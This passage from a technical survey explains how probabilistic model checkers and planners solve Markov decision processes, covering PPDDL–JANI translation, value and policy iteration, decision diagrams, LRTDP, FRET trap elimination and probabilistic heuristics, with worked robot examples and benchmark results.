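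- Automata can communicate only through shared variables. With handshake synchronisation, PPDDL would need a separate action for each combination of edges that can occur together. Five automata with four matching edges each would need $4^5=1{,}024$ actions.
- The property must ask for the maximum probability of $F\,\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a condition on a single state. More complex formulas would require the automaton constructions that can enlarge an MDP doubly exponentially.

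The handshake restriction matters most in practice, because existing JANI benchmarks rarely use the other excluded features. The exponential growth behind it also occurs outside PPDDL. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021) reports it when a translator merges several PRISM modules into one. Auxiliary variables and actions could coordinate the automata without creating every combination, but Klauck and colleagues rejected this option because it would change the model and could bias the comparison. They used a modified version of the dining cryptographers benchmark without handshakes.

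### What grounding does to arithmetic

A planner usually starts by grounding the PPDDL model, which means replacing each parameterised action with one copy per combination of objects. The original `move` action has two parameters and the problem has three rooms, so there are nine combinations. Only two of them match a `next` fact, and a good grounding procedure never creates the other seven.

The arithmetic tables allow the same kind of pruning, but they can't keep the number of copies small when an edge involves several variables. Take a guard that tests $(x_1+x_2)\cdot y$, where each variable ranges from 0 to 9. The PPDDL action needs five parameters, one for each variable, one for the sum and one for the product. The largest product is 162, so a model with an object for every integer from 0 to 162 has $163^5$, or about 115 billion, combinations. The tables fix the sum and the product once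 the three variables have values, which leaves at most 1,000 copies. With three more ten-valued variables in the guard, the limit would be a million.

A model checker keeps a single edge, however many variables the edge mentions, and evaluates the edge's expression in each state the checker reaches. Klauck and colleagues found that grounding produced many more actions than there were JANI edges in all but a few of the translated domains. On every instance of Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol, the planner ran out of memory during grounding.

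### From PPDDL to JANI

The reverse translation has to ground the model first, because JANI has no actions with objects as parameters. Probabilistic Fast Downward does this and also groups mutually exclusive facts into variables. For the robot, `(at r0)`, `(at r1)` and `(at r2)` become the three values of a position variable.

The translator then stores each variable as a bounded integer and creates an automaton with one location. Every ground action becomes an edge from that location back to itself, with the precondition as its guard and the effects as its assignments. The robot example produces two edges, one for moving from room 0 to room 1 and one for moving from room 1 to room 2. The PRISM model needed only one command because its author could write `pos+1`. The translator doesn't recover this pattern, so a corridor of 100 rooms would produce 99 edges.

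The growth is worse for actions with more parameters. Suppose ten trucks can drive between any two of 50 places. PPDDL needs only one `drive` action, with parameters for the truck, the origin and the destination, but the JANI version needs $10\times 50\times 49=24{,}500$ edges, each written out in JSON. Another place adds 1,000 more. A planning domain normally has one domain file for all its instances, and larger instances only list more objects. This is why the JANI files were orders of magnitude larger than the PPDDL originals in every planning domain in the comparison.

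PPDDL actions can also have conditional effects, such as "if the light is off, turn it on, and if it is on, turn it off". A JANI edge always carries out all the assignments of the outcome that occurs, so the translator splits such an action into two steps. The first step selects a random outcome. In the second, a separate automaton for each conditional effect either makes its change or does nothing, depending on its condition. Handshake synchronisation makes these automata act together, and all of them check their conditions before any variable changes. Otherwise, the second effect could turn the light off again right after the first turned it on.

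The benchmarks didn't need this construction. Probabilistic Fast Downward couldn't ground three competition domains with complex conditional effects, and the remaining domains were simple enough to rewrite without conditional effects.

Klauck and colleagues also built the MDPs from the different versions and found nearly the same number of states for almost every instance. Three domains had larger state spaces in JANI than in PRISM's language because Storm sometimes kept exploring past goal states when it read JANI. So the translations usually changed a model's description much more than its MDP.

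### The case for using automata in planning

Hoffmann, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Learn their Language?*, argue that for some problems planning researchers should adopt automata-network languages, particularly JANI, instead of extending PDDL again. When modelling drones, robots working with people, and Minecraft, they had repeatedly needed four features that planning languages support poorly. The table shows their ratings for some of the languages they compared. SHOP and Golog are planning systems that let the modeller specify part of the plan in advance.

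| Language | Other agents with known behaviour | Partly fixed plans | Random durations | Data structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPDDL | none | none | none | none |
| RDDL | full | none | none | limited |
| SHOP | none | full | none | full |
| Golog | limited | full | none | none |
| JANI | full | full | full | full |

One of their examples is riveting in aircraft assembly, where a robot holds the counterpiece for a human worker. The robot should inspect earlier rivets while the worker is on a break and be back in time. In the automata model, one automaton represents the worker, who goes on to another rivet with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes a break of random length. Another represents the robot, and the planner makes some of its choices. A PPDDL modeller would have to represent the worker's behaviour through additional actions, and PPDDL can't express the random durations.

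A drone example shows the value of data structures. To avoid collisions, a JANI model can record which positions are free in an array such as `free[x,y,z]` and look up the drone's next position. Most planning languages would need either an object for every coordinate, which makes grounding computationally intensive, or a precondition that checks every other drone.

The case is persuasive for the problems they describe, but the ratings don't show that JANI is better for planning in general. The four features came from the researchers' own applications, and the table has no column for actions with objects as parameters, where PDDL has a clear advantage. A PPDDL user can describe a new building by listing its rooms and connections, without changing the `move` action. A PRISM user may have to write a command for each connection, unless the room numbers follow a simple arithmetic pattern. Hoffmann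 and colleagues present JANI as an additional option and concede that it doesn't cover partly observed problems and that tools offer little support for distributed planning. PRISM, however, now supports partial observation.

### Tools that connect the two fields

The main way to translate between PPDDL and JANI is still a pair of scripts, one for each direction. The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a shared collection of models for verification tools, lists both, with a note that the script from JANI to PPDDL accepts only a restricted form of JANI and needs a file listing the model's arithmetic expressions.

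None of the main model checkers appears to read a planning language directly. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists JANI, PRISM's language, fault trees, Petri nets and probabilistic programs among Storm's inputs. Since then, users have also been able to define models in Python (Volk and colleagues). Klauck's doctoral thesis instead adapts heuristic search, the main type of planning algorithm, to general MDPs in the tool Modysh.

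RDDL is harder to translate to JANI. JANI's designers borrowed one feature from RDDL, transient variables, but the languages still differ. *Translating RDDL to JANI*, an undated project proposal from the University of Twente, states that no translation existed and that the conceptual differences between the languages make one difficult. No translator seems to have been completed since.

A newer format could avoid the language problem by storing the MDP itself. The unified Markov binary format (UMB), which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2026, lists every state, choice and probability in compact binary files. PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write it. A planner could export an MDP in this format and have a model checker analyse it without translation into JANI. Giving a model checker's UMB file to a planner would be less useful, because the file can record the variable values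 in each state but not the rules that generated the states. Planners need those rules to avoid generating every state, which a tool has already done by the time it has written the file.

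## How model checkers analyse the whole state space

A model checker usually generates every state the system can reach and then computes a value for each one. It first builds the MDP from the model file, then finds the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, and finally approximates the remaining probabilities numerically.

For example, a robot is in a hall and its goal is one floor up. If it takes the stairs, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes. It can also drive to a ramp and try to climb it. If it tries the climb, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5, crashes with probability 0.1, and ends up back in the hall with probability 0.4, where it can choose again.

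### Building the model and finding the certain cases

The tool starts from the initial state, works out which actions are available there, and computes their possible outcomes. It looks up each outcome in a table of known states, adds it if it is new, and continues until no unexplored state remains. For the robot, this produces four states: hall, ramp, goal and crash. If a model contains a counter with no upper limit, exploration never ends. Volk and colleagues explain that Stormvogel, a Python library for building such models, therefore stops at an adjustable maximum number of states.

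To find the states with maximum goal probability 0, the tool searches backwards from the goal. Any state the search doesn't reach has no path to the goal, which here applies only to the crash state. Finding the states with probability 1 takes a repeated search:

1. Start with a set $U$ that contains all states.
2. Ignore every action that has a possible outcome outside $U$. Remove from $U$ all states from which the remaining actions provide no path to the goal.
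3. Repeat step 2 until $U$ stops changing.

The first pass removes the crash state. In the second pass, the tool ignores both the stairs and the climb, since either can end in a crash, and only the goal is left in $U$. If the climb instead led to the goal with probability 0.6 and to the hall with probability 0.4, the hall and the ramp would both stay in $U$. This would establish that the robot can reach the goal with probability 1, without using the numbers 0.6 and 0.4. A numerical method might return 0.9999999, which would not settle whether the true value is 1.

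### Value iteration

For the hall and the ramp, the Bellman equation gives

$$
x_{\text{hall}}=\max\{0.8,\ x_{\text{ramp}}\},\qquad x_{\text{ramp}}=0.5+0.4\,x_{\text{hall}}.
$$

Value iteration sets both unknown values to 0 and repeatedly computes new values from the old ones.

| Round | Hall | Ramp | Best action in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | stairs |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.82 | stairs |
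| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | ramp |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.828 | ramp |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.828 | ramp |

The value after $k$ rounds is the highest probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. With one or two steps left, the robot should take the stairs. With three, it can try the ramp and still have time for the stairs if it rolls back. Both values approach $5/6$ (about 0.833), and the remaining error shrinks by 60% every two rounds. The tool stops when a round changes the values by less than a set amount, although this rule can stop it too early.

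Starting from 0 also prevents errors caused by traps, because an option to wait in the hall would only repeat the previous value, so it could never raise the result above $5/6$.

In practice, Storm and mcsta overwrite each value as soon as they compute a new one, so later updates in the same round can use it. The hall then reaches 0.828 in three rounds instead of five. The number of rounds now depends on the order of the updates. In a corridor of 100 rooms with the goal at the end, updating from the goal backwards gives every room its final value in one round, while updating from the other end takes 99. *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that value iteration took two to eight times as long on its benchmark models when their states were in random order.

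Topological value iteration sets the order in which it updates states by grouping them. It divides the MDP into strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states in which every state can be reached from every other. The hall and the ramp form one such component, but not an end component, because any policy that keeps trying the ramp will eventually leave by chance. A run that leaves a strongly connected component can't return, so the values inside depend only on that component and the components reachable from it.

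Suppose the goal is on the ground floor of a five-storey building and the robot can move down between floors but not up. The tool solves the ground floor first, then the floor above, and so on, each time treating the values below as fixed. Ordinary value iteration would update the top floor from the first round, when nearly all the values it depends on are still 0. If a model has no cycles, every component is a single state and needs only one update.

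Finding and handling the components also takes time. Hartmanns and colleagues report that topological processing sped up several of Storm's algorithms on many models, but made ordinary value iteration more than 30 times slower on some others. They suspect that Storm handles large numbers of small components inefficiently. Searching for states with probability 0 or 1 also slowed mcsta down on some models.

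### Storing the model as a decision diagram

All of this assumes that the transitions fit in memory. Symbolic methods store them as decision diagrams instead of listing them. A binary decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function of several bits. Each node tests one bit and branches on its value, and each path ends in yes or no. The diagram stores identical parts only once. A multi-terminal diagram can end in any number, so it can store probabilities. For a transition table, the diagram tests the bits of the current state $s$ and the next state $t$ and ends in $T(s,a,t)$.

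Diagrams stay small when a system consists of identical parts that don't affect each other. Suppose a robot has 20 sensors, and at each step every working sensor fails permanently with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each sensor has three possible transitions (it keeps working, it fails, or it stays failed), so a table of all possible joint transitions has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, entries. But the probability of a joint transition depends only on how many sensors keep working and how many fail, not on which ones, so all paths with the same two counts can share the rest of the diagram. The diagram needs only 4,620 nodes plus its end points. With 40 sensors, the table has about $10^{19}$ entries and the diagram 34,440 nodes plus its end points.

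This no longer works when every part restricts the others. Suppose 20 identical robots occupy 20 charging bays, one in each. If a diagram describes the possible arrangements one robot at a time, then after ten robots it has to distinguish every set of ten bays they might occupy. There are 184,756 such sets, and each needs its own node because it leaves different bays for the other robots. With 40 robots and 40 bays, the middle of the diagram alone would need about 138 billion nodes. Listing the robots in a different order doesn't help, since every robot restricts all the others equally.

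In other models the order of the bits makes a large difference. For example, the diagram for an action that leaves all 20 sensors unchanged only has to test whether each sensor's next bit equals its current bit. It needs 60 nodes if it tests the two bits of each sensor one after the other. If it tests all the current bits first, it needs a separate path for each of their $2^{20}$ combinations before it can compare them with the next bits, and it grows to 3,145,725 nodes. Diagrams are generally smaller when bits that depend on each other are close together. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb. PRISM largely follows the order in which the modeller declared the modules and variables, so rearranging a model file can change whether PRISM can solve it.

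Value iteration can also run entirely on diagrams. The tool stores the values as a diagram over the state bits, multiplies it by the transition diagram, sums over all next states, and takes the maximum over the actions. This updates all states at once, but it only saves memory if many states have the same value. If all the sensors use the same amount of power, the expected energy they use before they have all failed depends only on how many still work, so there are 21 different values for about a million states. If each sensor uses a different amount, every state can have its own value. The diagram then takes more memory than a plain list, even though the transition table hasn't changed.

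PRISM's hybrid engine avoids this by storing the transitions as a diagram and the values in an ordinary array. In the 20-sensor model, the array takes about 8 megabytes, while a full list of the transitions would take about 42 gigabytes at 12 bytes per entry. Each update is slower than with a plain list because the engine has to follow paths through the diagram to find the probabilities. The array also has to hold a value for every state, so a model with 2 billion states needs 16 gigabytes for one set of values at 8 bytes each. Storm's mixed method instead builds and analyses the model as diagrams but converts the part needed for the numerical step into ordinary lists. Hensel and colleagues describe PRISM's hybrid engine as a cross between Storm's method and a fully symbolic one.

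### Policy iteration and linear programming

Value iteration only approaches the answer, but two other methods reach it in a finite number of steps if there are no rounding errors.

Policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its exact values by solving a system of linear equations, and then switches to a better action wherever there is one. Suppose the robot's first policy is to take the stairs. The hall then has value 0.8 and the ramp $0.5+0.4\times 0.8=0.82$. Driving to the ramp is better, so the policy changes. Under the new policy both values are $5/6$, no further switch helps, and the method stops. The method always ends because there are finitely many policies and each round improves on the last, but in the worst case it needs exponentially many rounds.

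Linear programming turns the Bellman equation into a set of inequalities. The value of a state must be at least as high as the value of each of its actions, and the solver looks for the smallest numbers that satisfy this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & x_{\text{hall}}+x_{\text{ramp}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\text{hall}}\ge 0.8,\qquad x_{\text{hall}}\ge x_{\text{ramp}},\\
& x_{\text{ramp}}\ge 0.5+0.4\,x_{\text{hall}}.
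\end{aligned}
$$

The last two inequalities imply $0.6\,x_{\text{hall}}\ge 0.5$, so the solution is again $5/6$ for both. This program, which has a variable for the value of each state, is the dual of the one with occupation measures, which has a variable for how often the policy takes each action. Of the three methods, linear programming is the only one known to run in polynomial time.

### Which algorithm works best in practice

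Model checkers nevertheless mostly use value iteration, and *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives scalability and performance as the reasons. In the first version of their practitioner's guide, published in 2023, Hartmanns and colleagues investigated whether the field had concentrated on the wrong family of algorithms. They ran all three methods on 367 problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, using two independently written tools, Storm and mcsta, and ten linear programming solvers. They measured only the time needed to solve an MDP already in memory, so the results don't cover decision diagrams or methods that explore only part of a model.

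Optimistic value iteration, which guesses an upper bound from the current values and then checks it, performed best. Ordinary value iteration was somewhat faster but gave several wrong answers. Linear programming was almost always slower than the other methods, despite its better worst-case guarantee.

These benchmarks may have favoured value iteration, since many came from developers whose tools use it by default. Its lead was smaller on 18 problems that were hard for value iteration. The team also tested 200 MDPs from a study of runtime monitoring. Many transitions in these models lead back to the initial state. Linear programming with the commercial solver Gurobi usually took less than a second on them, but its results were correct for only 155 problems and completely wrong for the other 45. Optimistic value iteration made no mistakes but finished only 116 problems. Policy iteration with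 exact fractions, the slowest kind of arithmetic, did well and was a better choice for these models than the usual default.

The 2023 benchmarks also contained no traps of the kind that cause difficulties for value iteration, a gap that matters for planning problems. The revised guide uses a new set of 80 problems, made up of 50 from the old collection, 18 robot-style grid worlds and 12 models chosen for their end components. To be included, a problem had to take at least one method more than five seconds and be solved by at least one method within two minutes. The table shows some of the results with a limit of 15 minutes per problem and few optimisations switched on.

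| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Ordinary value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi in Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, HiGHS (open source) in mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear programming, SoPlex with exact fractions in Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Only 71 of the problems have a known answer, so the "correct" column includes some results that nobody could check. The gap between value iteration and linear programming is too wide for these unchecked results to explain.

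The differences among the more careful versions of value iteration were much less clear. In Storm, optimistic value iteration and interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound together, each solved 77 problems. Earlier papers had found the optimistic version clearly better. Switching from Storm's implementation of an algorithm to mcsta's often changed the running time as much as switching algorithms did.

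Choosing the fastest of four configurations for each problem came close to choosing the fastest of all the methods, but no single method did. The team also repeated some of the experiments on different computers, using nine in all. The overall ranking held, but on more than ten problems, one algorithm could be 30% faster than another on one computer and no faster on a different one. A lead of that size on a few models is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is better.

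### Current tools and attempts to scale further

Storm offers all three families of algorithms, can calculate with exact fractions, and lets the user store a model as plain lists, as diagrams or with its mixed method. Volk and colleagues also demonstrate its use on interval MDPs, in which the modeller gives a range instead of a single number for a transition probability, and on models in which the state is partly hidden. PRISM offers a similar choice of storage methods, including its hybrid engine, and handles timed automata. An extension adds games between several players. The Modest Toolset's mcsta stores states explicitly and can move parts of a very large model to disk. It offers several versions of value iteration and many linear programming solvers but not policy iteration.

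Tools can also shrink an MDP before they solve it. Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically, but Hartmanns and colleagues found that on almost all of the 80 problems, computing which states to merge took more time than the merging saved. A simpler reduction in mcsta removes states from which every policy is certain to reach the same later state within a fixed number of steps. This cut the running time substantially on many problems, although mcsta solved one fewer problem with it.

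Hierarchical refinement aims to concentrate computation where values vary most. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) added a method of this kind, SHARP, to PRISM. SHARP divides the states into blocks and runs value iteration on each block separately, holding the values just outside the block fixed. It solves a block again only if those outside values change enough, and splits a block if the gap between its highest and lowest values is too large. In a warehouse with 36 grid positions, for example, it starts with nine blocks of four and may later split the one containing the goal. The resulting policy is close to optimal if each block's solution is accurate and the values at the boundaries have settled.

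On models with up to a million states, SHARP was up to twice as fast as PRISM's explicit engine. That is a modest gain against a fairly slow baseline. Storm has solved models more than a hundred times larger with explicit storage. SHARP also keeps every state in memory, so it can reduce the number of updates but not the size of the model.

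## How planners search only part of the state space

A planner that maximises goal probability needs only the value of the initial state. Model checkers usually compute the value of every reachable state. Heuristic search tries to avoid most of that work by keeping an upper bound on each state's value, which can show that an action isn't worth exploring.

In the earlier hall example, the stairs take the robot to the goal with probability 0.8, and repeatedly trying the ramp succeeds with probability $5/6$. Suppose a third route leads through a warehouse with a million possible states, and the robot crashes on the way in with probability 0.3. No state has a value above 1, so the warehouse route is worth at most 0.7, which is less than the stairs. The planner can therefore rule it out without generating the million states.

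If the crash probability on the way in were only 0.1, the warehouse route could succeed with probability up to 0.9. That is more than the ramp's $5/6$, so the planner would have to search the route further unless it had a tighter bound. For example, if a quick calculation showed that no policy succeeds from the warehouse entrance with probability above 0.9, the route would succeed with probability at most $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the planner could discard it. Planning researchers call a function that supplies such estimates a heuristic. A heuristic is admissible if it never underestimates a state's maximum goal probability. An inadmissible heuristic could make the planner discard the best action.

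Ordinary value iteration starts its values at 0 and raises them, so a planner can't use them to rule anything out this way. A low value for the warehouse might only mean that the algorithm hasn't explored it yet.

### Labelled real-time dynamic programming

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) simulates runs of the system, called trials, from the initial state. In each state it visits, it computes the value of every action from the successors' current values and gives the state the highest result. It then takes the action with that value, called the greedy action, draws one of its outcomes at random and continues from there. In their lecture notes *Real-time Dynamic Programming*, Helmert and Röger point out that RTDP keeps updating states whose values have already converged and has no rule for when to stop.

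Labelled RTDP (LRTDP), which Bonet and Geffner introduced in *Labeled RTDP* (2003), adds a check after each trial. The algorithm goes through the trial's states in reverse order. For each one, it examines that state and every state reachable from it through greedy actions. If an update would change none of their values by more than a small tolerance, it labels them all as solved, and later trials stop when they reach a solved state. Otherwise it updates their values and starts another trial. The search ends when the initial state is solved.

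For the robot in the hall, every state starts with a value of 1 except the crash state, which has a value of 0. The first trial uses the original crash probability of 0.3 on the way into the warehouse and goes as follows.

1. In the hall, the stairs are worth 0.8, the warehouse route 0.7 and the drive to the ramp 1. The hall keeps its value of 1, and the robot drives to the ramp.
2. At the ramp, the climb is worth $0.5+0.4\times 1=0.9$, so the ramp's value falls to 0.9. Suppose the random draw takes the robot to the goal, which ends the trial.
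3. The check follows the climb from the ramp back to the hall, whose value would now fall from 1 to 0.9. The ramp is therefore not solved yet. The algorithm updates the hall to 0.9 and then the ramp to $0.5+0.4\times 0.9=0.86$.

If the later trials also end after one climb, the values approach $5/6$ from above:

| After trial | Hall | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
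| 3 | 0.835 | 0.834 |

With a tolerance of 0.00005, LRTDP labels the hall as solved after the sixth trial. It has created a state for the warehouse entrance, which an action in the hall can lead to, but none of the states beyond it. The random draws affect only which states the algorithm updates. Each update uses the exact probabilities in the model, so the result has no sampling error.

### Why the search settles on waiting

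Heuristic search algorithms such as LRTDP were originally for stochastic shortest path problems, and they can fail on goal probability. The three-state robot, which can take the short route, take the long route or wait, shows how. Its start state has an initial value of 1, and the first update gives

$$
\max\{\,0.9,\ 0.98,\ 1\,\}=1.
$$

The start state's value of 1 comes from waiting, which leads back to the same state, so further updates don't change it. The first trial would never end, so versions of LRTDP for goal probability also end a trial when they reach a state whose value is no longer changing. LRTDP's check for solved states then follows the greedy action back to the start, finds nothing to update and labels the start as solved. The search returns a goal probability of 1 and a policy that waits forever.

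Minimising expected cost avoids this problem. With a penalty of 100 for a crash, the long route has an expected cost of 8. The start's estimated cost begins too low, at 0, but waiting costs 1, so the updates raise the estimate to 1, 2, 3 and so on. Once the estimate reaches 8, waiting has an estimated cost of 9, so the long route is the best action. In a goal-probability problem, waiting adds no cost, so the updates leave the value at 1.

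Starting from 0 would avoid the error, as it does in value iteration, but the planner would lose the upper bounds that let it skip parts of the state space.

### Removing traps between searches

Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, found a way to keep the upper bounds. One of their motivating examples is the shutdown of a nuclear reactor, where an operator can lower the control rods and raise them again any number of times. Their method, FRET (find, revise and eliminate traps), alternates between searching and removing traps:

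1. Run a heuristic search, such as LRTDP, until the values stop changing.
2. Build a graph of the states that greedy actions can reach from the initial state. In this graph, look for traps, which here means groups of states that can all reach one another, contain no goal and have no greedy action leading out.
3. For each trap, consider every action that can lead out of it, including those that aren't greedy. If there is none, the trap's states are all dead ends and get the value 0. Otherwise, they all get the value of the best exit.
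4. Repeat until the graph contains no traps.

For the three-state robot, the first search gives the start a value of 1 and makes waiting the greedy action. The graph then contains only the start and a loop back to it, which is a trap. The robot can leave by the short route, worth 0.9, or the long route, worth 0.98, so FRET lowers the start's value to 0.98. FRET can also merge a trap into a single state and drop the actions that stay inside it, which here removes waiting. The second search compares only the two routes and selects the long one. Its graph has no trap, so FRET stops with the correct value of 0.98.

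The new value can't be too low because any policy that gets from the trap to the goal must use one of the exits, and the values used to assess the exits are upper bounds. All states in a trap can have the same value because moving between them doesn't reduce the chance of success. For example, if a robot can go back and forth between two rooms and only the second has an exit, with value 0.7, then both rooms have value 0.7.

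Correct values alone don't guarantee a good policy. If the start state has the value 0.98 and waiting is still available there, waiting also has the value 0.98, so a policy that picks any greedy action might wait forever. FRET therefore builds the policy backwards from the goal, adding a state only when some action there can lead to a state already added.

FRET looks for traps only where greedy actions lead. It may need several rounds, since removing one trap can change the greedy action to one that leads into another. Kolobov and colleagues rejected the alternative of merging all the traps before the search, because finding them all generally means visiting the whole state space.

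One experiment compared FRET with value iteration on Exploding Blocks World, a competition domain in which a robot stacks blocks that may blow up. With 2 GB of memory, FRET solved the first six of the 15 problems, while value iteration solved four. FRET also took less time on the sixth problem than value iteration took on the fourth. However, only FRET used SixthSense, a program that recognises dead ends, so the experiment couldn't show whether FRET's advantage came from searching selectively or from recognising dead ends.

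### Checking one greedy policy instead of all of them

In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) separated these two effects with a much larger experiment. They also changed the second step of FRET. The original method, which they call FRET-V, follows every greedy action in a state, while their variant, FRET-π, follows only the action that the current policy selects.

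The difference is large when many actions tie for best, as they do early in a search, when most states still have the value 1. Suppose a robot in the building with 100 positions and 20 doors can reach the goal without risk through ten states. Any other move that looks equally safe is also greedy, so FRET-V may have to build a graph of up to 105 million states. If the current policy follows the ten-state path, FRET-π examines only those ten states, finds no trap and stops. The policy is optimal because it achieves the upper bound, even if there are traps elsewhere.

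The experiment used 1,089 problems, drawn from planning competitions, transport with limited resources, and simulated attacks on computer networks. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Only 164 of the problems had cycles and could therefore contain traps. The table gives geometric means for four of these domains, over the nontrivial problems that all the methods solved. Both versions of FRET used LRTDP, and none of the methods used dead-end detection.

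| Domain | Value iteration | FRET-V | FRET-π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | 1.2 million states, 7.3 s | 1.2 million states, 60 s | 500 states, under 0.1 s |
| Rovers | 2.8 million states, 33 s | 2.8 million states, 440 s | 15,200 states, 1.8 s |
| TPP | 1.3 million states, 12 s | 1.3 million states, 140 s | 112,600 states, 33 s |
| NoMystery | 2.6 million states, 22 s | 2.6 million states, 134 s | 433,000 states, 627 s |

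In these domains, FRET-V visited about as many states as value iteration and took several times as long. FRET-π visited far fewer states, but this didn't always save time. In NoMystery, it removed so few traps per round that it needed more than 20,000 rounds on average, compared with 11 for FRET-V.

### Recognising dead ends

A planner can improve its initial bounds by recognising dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. The usual method is to let the planner choose the outcome of every random event. For example, if moving to the next room succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash, the planner replaces this action with two deterministic ones, "move and arrive" and "move and crash". If no sequence of these deterministic actions leads from a state to the goal, that state is a dead end.

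Finding such a sequence can still be hard, so planners use quick tests from planning without chance. One of them, $h^{\max}$, ignores that actions can make conditions false. If the goal is unreachable even with this simplification, the state must be a dead end, although the test can miss other dead ends. When the robot has a limited supply of a resource such as energy, a lower bound on how much it still needs is more useful. For example, if the battery holds five units of energy and even the luckiest path needs seven, the planner can set the state's value to 0. LM-cut, another heuristic from planning without chance, computes such bounds.

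Steinmetz and colleagues used the same dead-end tests in value iteration and LRTDP, with LM-cut for the problems without cycles and $h^{\max}$ for those with cycles. They ran LRTDP inside FRET only on the problems with cycles, because the others can't contain traps. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Method | No cycles (925 problems) | With cycles (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|
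| Value iteration | 546 | 81 |
| Value iteration with dead-end detection | 658 | 83 |
| LRTDP (FRET-V for cycles) | 581 | 81 |
| LRTDP with dead-end detection (FRET-V for cycles) | 718 | 84 |
| LRTDP (FRET-π for cycles) | 581 | 96 |
| LRTDP with dead-end detection (FRET-π for cycles) | 718 | 105 |

On problems without cycles, value iteration solved 112 more problems when dead-end detection was added, while switching to LRTDP without dead-end detection solved only 35 more. On problems with cycles, dead-end detection made little difference to value iteration, and most of the gain came from FRET-π.

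On the experiment's 15 Exploding Blocks World problems, value iteration using $h^{\max}$ to recognise dead ends solved six, as many as FRET-V with the same test. Recognising dead ends therefore explains much of the advantage FRET seemed to have in the 2011 result. FRET-π with LRTDP and $h^{\max}$ solved 14.

A search that visits fewer states can still be slower. On problems without cycles, value iteration needs only one update per state, while LRTDP may need many. Steinmetz and colleagues found that value iteration was often faster on the cycle-free problems it could solve. In some models, there are also few states to skip. On three of the network-attack problems, LRTDP without dead-end detection visited as many states as value iteration, about 74,300 on average, and took 3.8 seconds, compared with 0.9 for value iteration.

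The upper bounds help more with proving a policy optimal than with finding it. On problems without cycles, a depth-first search that kept only lower bounds found an optimal policy sooner than LRTDP in 56% of the nontrivial cases that both solved. But unless that policy was certain to succeed, the depth-first search had to explore everything to rule out a better one.

### Heuristics that use the probabilities

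Dead-end tests are crude because they ignore how likely each outcome is. A state from which the robot succeeds once in a thousand runs gets the same initial value, 1, as one from which it always succeeds.

*Pattern Databases for Goal-Probability Maximization in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced heuristics that take the probabilities into account. A pattern database keeps only some of the model's variables, solves the smaller problem and stores the resulting values in a table. Ignoring the other variables never makes the goal harder to reach, so each stored value is an upper bound for the full problem. The method works with probabilities because the smaller problem is still an MDP. Merging states arbitrarily may not produce an MDP, because the same action can have different probabilities in the merged states.

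Suppose a robot must pick up two parts, and it breaks the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. A table that covers only the first part gives an upper bound of 0.9 on the probability of success, and one that covers only the second gives 0.8. If the breakages are independent, the planner can multiply the two bounds and get 0.72, the exact answer. But if the robot carries both parts in one box and drops the box with probability 0.1, each table gives 0.9, and the true probability is also 0.9. The product, 0.81, would be too low and could make the planner discard the best action. Klößner and colleagues identify conditions under which multiplication preserves the upper bound.

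In their experiments, even pattern databases that ignored the probabilities often beat earlier heuristics, and the probabilistic ones sometimes did significantly better still. The choice of variables also matters, because a small set may miss the main risks and a large one requires a lot of computation to build the table. Klößner and several of the same colleagues addressed this choice in a follow-up paper, *Pattern Selection Strategies for Pattern Databases in Probabilistic Planning*.

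### Growing a linear program

I-dual, the algorithm by Trevizan and colleagues that Baumgartner's planner builds on, searches selectively without needing FRET. It solves a linear program for part of the MDP and extends that part only from states the solution reaches. As Klauck and colleagues describe it, the algorithm treats fringe states, those at the edge of the explored part, as goals unless a heuristic gives a lower estimate. It stops when the solution no longer reaches any fringe states.

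For the robot in the hall, the ramp and the warehouse entrance are fringe states at first. The variables are occupation measures, as in the linear program for capping crashes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 0.8\,x_{\text{stairs}}+x_{\text{ramp}}+0.7\,x_{\text{warehouse}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\text{stairs}}+x_{\text{ramp}}+x_{\text{warehouse}}=1,
\end{aligned}
$$

with no variable below 0. The solution always drives to the ramp, so i-dual adds the climb to the program:

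$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & 0.8\,x_{\text{stairs}}+0.5\,x_{\text{climb}}+0.7\,x_{\text{warehouse}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\text{stairs}}+x_{\text{ramp}}+x_{\text{warehouse}}-0.4\,x_{\text{climb}}=1,\\
& x_{\text{climb}}=x_{\text{ramp}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The robot now tries the ramp $5/3$ times on average and succeeds with probability $0.5\times 5/3=5/6$. The solution never uses the warehouse route, so the algorithm stops.

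Traps don't mislead i-dual because only flow that reaches a goal or a fringe state counts towards the objective, and waiting contributes none.

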